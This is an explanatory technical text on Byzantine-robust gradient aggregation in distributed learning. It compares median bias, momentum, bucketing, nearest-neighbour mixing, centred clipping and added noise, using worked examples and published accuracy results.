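The median's bias disappears only when the aggregate equals the average, so every method that reduces the bias brings the server closer to averaging. Larger batches and momentum reduce the bias from skewed noise without lowering the number of bad workers the server can tolerate, but they don't reduce the bias from differences between workers' data. Methods that help with those differences tolerate fewer bad workers, require knowing how much honest updates vary, or slow down training.

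### Larger batches and worker momentum

Making batches ten times as large reduces the bias that skewed noise causes in the median to a tenth, but each round then takes ten times as much computation. In the example of exponentially distributed data, going from 10 to 100 examples per worker reduces the bias from 0.033 to 0.0033.

Worker momentum has a similar effect but reuses gradients from earlier rounds. In the version that *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* recommends, each worker keeps a running average v of its gradients g and sends v to the server:

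v_new = β·v_old + (1 − β)·g

Momentum with β = 0.9 averages roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, this divides the variance of each worker's update by (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19. It also reduces the median's bias from skewness to about 7% of its former size, from 0.033 to 0.002 in the example. Each worker must store one extra vector, and a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

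Momentum also recovers most of the precision that the median loses under Gaussian noise. If a worker's updates in two rounds have correlation ρ, the covariance between the two rounds' medians is proportional to arcsin(ρ), and the covariance between their means is proportional to ρ with the same constant. Within a single round, ρ is 1 and arcsin(1) = π/2, so the median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's. For rounds further apart, arcsin(ρ) is close to ρ and the difference nearly vanishes. Summed over all pairs of rounds, with β = 0.9, many workers and small steps, the trained model's variance is only about 10% higher with the median than with averaging. Each gradient stays in the running average for many rounds, and different workers are in the middle in different rounds, so the median eventually uses information from most of them.

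None of this makes workers with different data more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that accuracy still drops a lot with larger batches when each worker holds different classes. Larger batches can even increase the bias. For example, suppose 51 workers have an exact gradient of −1 and another 50 have +1. If batch noise has a standard deviation of 1, the two groups overlap and the median averages about −0.01, almost the same as the mean. With batches 25 times as large, the noise falls to 0.2, the groups separate and the median averages about −0.55, while with exact gradients it is −1.

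### Bucketing

Bucketing mixes the workers' updates before the server applies a robust rule. In every round, the server

1. shuffles the m updates at random,
2. divides them into buckets of s updates each, and
3. averages each bucket and takes the median of the bucket averages.

Each bucket average combines s times as many examples, so the bias from skewness falls by a factor of s. The variance barely changes. A bucket average has variance σ²/s, but only m/s buckets remain, so for many buckets and Gaussian noise the median's variance is

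(π/2) · (σ²/s) / (m/s) = πσ²/(2m)

which is the same as without bucketing. The table shows the result for 100 workers, again with ten exponentially distributed examples each for the bias.

| Workers per bucket | Buckets | Excess variance over the mean, Gaussian noise | Bias | Bad workers tolerated in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55% | 0.033 | 49 |
| 2 | 50 | 53% | 0.016 | 24 |
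| 5 | 20 | 47% | 0.006 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 38% | 0.003 | 4 |

The tolerance falls because one bad worker spoils its whole bucket. Wang and colleagues observed this with 20 workers in buckets of two. Ten buckets can withstand four bad ones, and the bucketed rules failed once more than four workers were bad. Without bucketing, the same rules had withstood at least six bad workers. Random shuffling offers little protection because five bad workers land in five different buckets in about half of all rounds, and one such round can ruin the model.

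Bucketing also reduces the effect of heterogeneous data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with s updates per bucket, the expected squared distance between two honest bucket averages is at most 1/s of the bound for two honest updates. If we pair the 101 workers that hold −1 or +1, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is almost always 0 and the bias practically vanishes.

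A small minority benefits less from bucketing. If a tenth of many workers send 1 and the rest send 0, only 19% of pairs contain a 1, and the median is still 0. The minority affects the median only when more than half the buckets contain at least one of its members, which takes buckets of seven. But buckets that large would also let the same number of Byzantine workers corrupt more than half of them.

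Karimireddy and colleagues set the bucket size according to the share of Byzantine workers the operator expects. An operator who expects 5% would use buckets of about nine, and one who expects none would put all the workers in one bucket, which is ordinary averaging. Their proof that bucketed medians recover the exact average without Byzantine workers relies on choosing the size this way. With fixed buckets of two, as in their experiments, some bias can remain, which probably explains why the coordinate-wise median still lost three points on heterogeneous data.

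### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that random buckets add randomness even when workers compute exact gradients. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the m − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the m averages. With f = 0, each average includes all the workers, so every average equals the mean, as does the result. The server has to compute the distance between every pair of updates, or about half a million distances for a thousand workers. Krum requires a similar amount of computation.

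When f is positive, mixing removes the influence that small minorities have on the mean and reduces that of larger ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers send 1 and the rest send 0. With f = 10, mixing replaces each majority worker's value with the average of 80 zeros and 10 ones, so the median after mixing is about 0.11. The true mean is 0.2 and the ordinary median is 0. If only 10 workers sent 1, the median after mixing would be 0.

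Mixing can also increase the bias. In the example of three workers whose losses are lowest at 1, 2 and 10, setting f = 1 averages each worker's position with its nearest neighbour's. The three positions become 1.5, 1.5 and 6, so training settles at 1.5. This is further from the best value, 4.33, than the ordinary median, which settles at 2.

The theory allows for this. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient κ, the limit on its squared error relative to the spread of the honest updates, to at most

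8f(κ + 1)/(m − f)

This is zero when f = 0. Wang and colleagues note that it guarantees an improvement only if f/m is less than κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always below one ninth. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* generalises the idea as "robust mixing" and proposes a version with a better guarantee.

Unlike bucketing, mixing works whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very heterogeneous data. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the coordinate-wise median reached 19% accuracy alone, 43% with bucketing and 75% with mixing. They ran the robust rules only under attack, so these results do not show how mixing affects accuracy when there is no attack.

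*ProDiGy* (2025) tested aggregation rules on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with ten workers, both with and without an attack. When the workers had identical data, taking several local steps per round appeared to improve accuracy without an attack, and adding local momentum and mixing made the rules considerably more robust. With heterogeneous data, neither local steps nor momentum helped consistently, which is expected because both mainly reduce sampling noise.

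### Centred clipping

Centred clipping limits the distance over which any update can pull the aggregate. The server starts from a centre v, usually the previous round's aggregate, and computes

v_new = v + (1/m) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server counts an update in full if it is within the radius τ of v, and otherwise shortens its difference from v to length τ. If all m updates are within τ, their differences from v sum to m times the difference between the mean and v, so a single step returns the exact mean, even if the updates are skewed or the workers' data differ widely.

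For the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11 with v = 4, a radius of 7 or more gives the mean, 5. If the 11 becomes a million, a radius of exactly 7 still gives 5, because the server shortens the difference between a million and v to 7. With a radius of 5, the result is 4.71 in both cases.

A large radius does no harm in a clean run but allows more damage in an attack, since each bad worker can shift the result by up to τ/m. A small radius mostly slows training if all the updates are about equally far from v. At distance r, the server moves v a fraction τ/r of the way towards the mean, so the step is too short but in the right direction. This may be why *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* found similar accuracy for radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, although those tests included attackers. The bias returns when some honest workers' updates are much farther from v than others, because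 clipping then reduces the influence of the distant workers.

The server cannot derive a suitable clipping radius from the rule. Karimireddy and colleagues used a radius of τ = 10 without momentum, including in the clean runs where clipping matched averaging. With momentum, they increased τ in proportion to 1/(1 − β). They called adjusting the radius automatically an important open question. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) also uses a radius of 10, with three clipping steps per round.

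Clipping has no effect when every update is within the radius. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, argues that clipping and the geometric median never fully switch off and so always reduce the influence of honest but unusual workers, but this is true only of the geometric median. FedTether sets its threshold from the updates. The server compares each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median with the typical squared distance. Updates inside a "dead zone" keep their full weight, and the weight falls exponentially outside it. If all updates are inside, the result is exactly the weighted average.

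Honest updates can fall outside the dead zone. With Al-Masri's settings, an update is certain to be inside only if its distance from the median is at most about 1.6 times that of the typical update. When the other distances are similar, an honest worker whose update is three times as far away as the typical one gets practically no weight. Centred clipping would reduce the same worker's influence but leave it noticeable.

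Al-Masri tested FedTether on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and heterogeneous data, varying the number of attackers from zero to four. The attack was stealthy, and averaging withstands it fairly well. FedTether stayed close to averaging at every number of attackers, but the published accuracies are all for runs with attackers. With three attackers, FedTether reached 68.5%, averaging 68.1%, the geometric median 60.9% and the coordinate-wise median 49.2%. The medians' lower accuracy may therefore be partly due to the attack.

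### Adding noise

Chen and colleagues reduce the median's bias by having each worker add independent, symmetric noise of scale b to every entry of its gradient before the server takes the coordinate-wise median. If the noise is much larger than the differences between workers, the chance that a worker's noisy value falls below a point z is almost a linear function of z − uᵢ, where uᵢ is the worker's original value. The median is the point where these chances average one half. Because the chances are almost linear, the differences z − uᵢ nearly sum to zero at that point, so the median is close to the mean of the original values.

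They prove that the gap between the expected median and the mean falls at least as fast as 1/b, while the variance of the median grows as b². For Gaussian noise and many workers, the gap eventually falls even faster, as 1/b². The table shows both effects for 99 workers, split into three groups of 33 whose losses are lowest at 1, 2 and 10 respectively.

| Noise scale b | Training settles near | Distance from the best value, 4.33 | Random error of the median in one round |
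|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 0.07 | 1.30 |

Smaller steps can average out the random error over many rounds, but they slow training. To remove the bias in the limit, Chen and colleagues let b grow in proportion to (Td)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds and d the number of parameters. Their bound on the squared gradient then shrinks as d^(3/4)/T^(1/4), compared with √d/√T for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four. For a million parameters and 10,000 rounds, b would be about 316 in every coordinate, far larger than typical gradient entries.

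Chen and colleagues expect a constant, moderate amount of noise to be enough in practice, partly because training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. They tested this without Byzantine workers by using signSGD with majority vote to train a two-layer network on MNIST, with each machine holding images of only one or two of the ten digits.

On a small subset of the data, with five machines holding 100 images each, signSGD without noise stopped improving while the true gradient was still large. Adding Gaussian noise or computing gradients on random batches made the gradient small. According to the theory, the noise was too weak to close the gap, so it may also have helped by increasing exploration during training. On the full dataset with ten machines, training and test accuracy were very poor without noise and improved with it. These experiments support adding noise to signSGD, but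 they do not test the median itself or compare either method with averaging.

Random batches already supply some of this noise, so larger batches can increase the bias when workers hold different data. The added noise also makes an attack more harmful. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, they can shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations, which is about 1.4 when the noise has scale 10 and the differences between workers are small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff between robustness and accuracy in clean runs.

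### The cost of unused tolerance

Even when no bad workers are present, the loss in accuracy depends on how many the rule is set to withstand. Chen, Zhang and Huang measured this by training ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. They varied the number of values that the server discards at each end from zero to seven. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. In the last column, four Byzantine workers send random noise.

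| Tolerance | Clean, strongly heterogeneous | Clean, moderately heterogeneous | Clean, nearly identical data | Four attackers, strongly heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 54.6 |
| 7 (median) | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 43.7 |

The median lost 22 points of accuracy on strongly heterogeneous data, more than in the digit-recognition experiments, but only two to four points on the milder splits. Noise cannot explain the larger loss, because a trimmed mean with a tolerance of two already lost 12.6 points, although its efficiency under Gaussian noise is above 0.9. The likely cause is bias from the workers' different data. The published figures do not show how much accuracy varied between runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

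With a tolerance of four and strongly heterogeneous data, accuracy was higher with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). The trimmed mean always discards eight values per coordinate. Without attackers, all eight come from honest workers. When attackers send large random values, up to four of the eight may be theirs, so the rule discards fewer honest values, which probably explains the higher accuracy.

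The worst-case theory ranks these two situations the other way round. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that if a workers are actually Byzantine and the rule has tolerance f, with f at least a, its coefficient κ is at least

f/(m − a − f)

For 16 workers and a tolerance of four attackers (f = 4), the limit is 0.33 in a clean run and 0.5 with four attackers, because a worst-case attacker is more harmful than random noise. In both cases the limit grows with f. Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of the limit, but the constant in the proof is 84, so the result is of little use for predicting the accuracy of an actual run.

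Centred clipping with a fixed radius τ can return the exact mean in a clean run without contradicting this limit, because it does not meet the definition of robustness behind κ. Under that definition, f workers must have no effect on the result whenever all the others agree, but with clipping they can still move it by up to fτ/m. Wang and colleagues prove that clipping does meet the definition if the radius adapts to the spread of the honest updates, but the server then has to estimate that spread, and an honest but unusual update may fall outside the radius.
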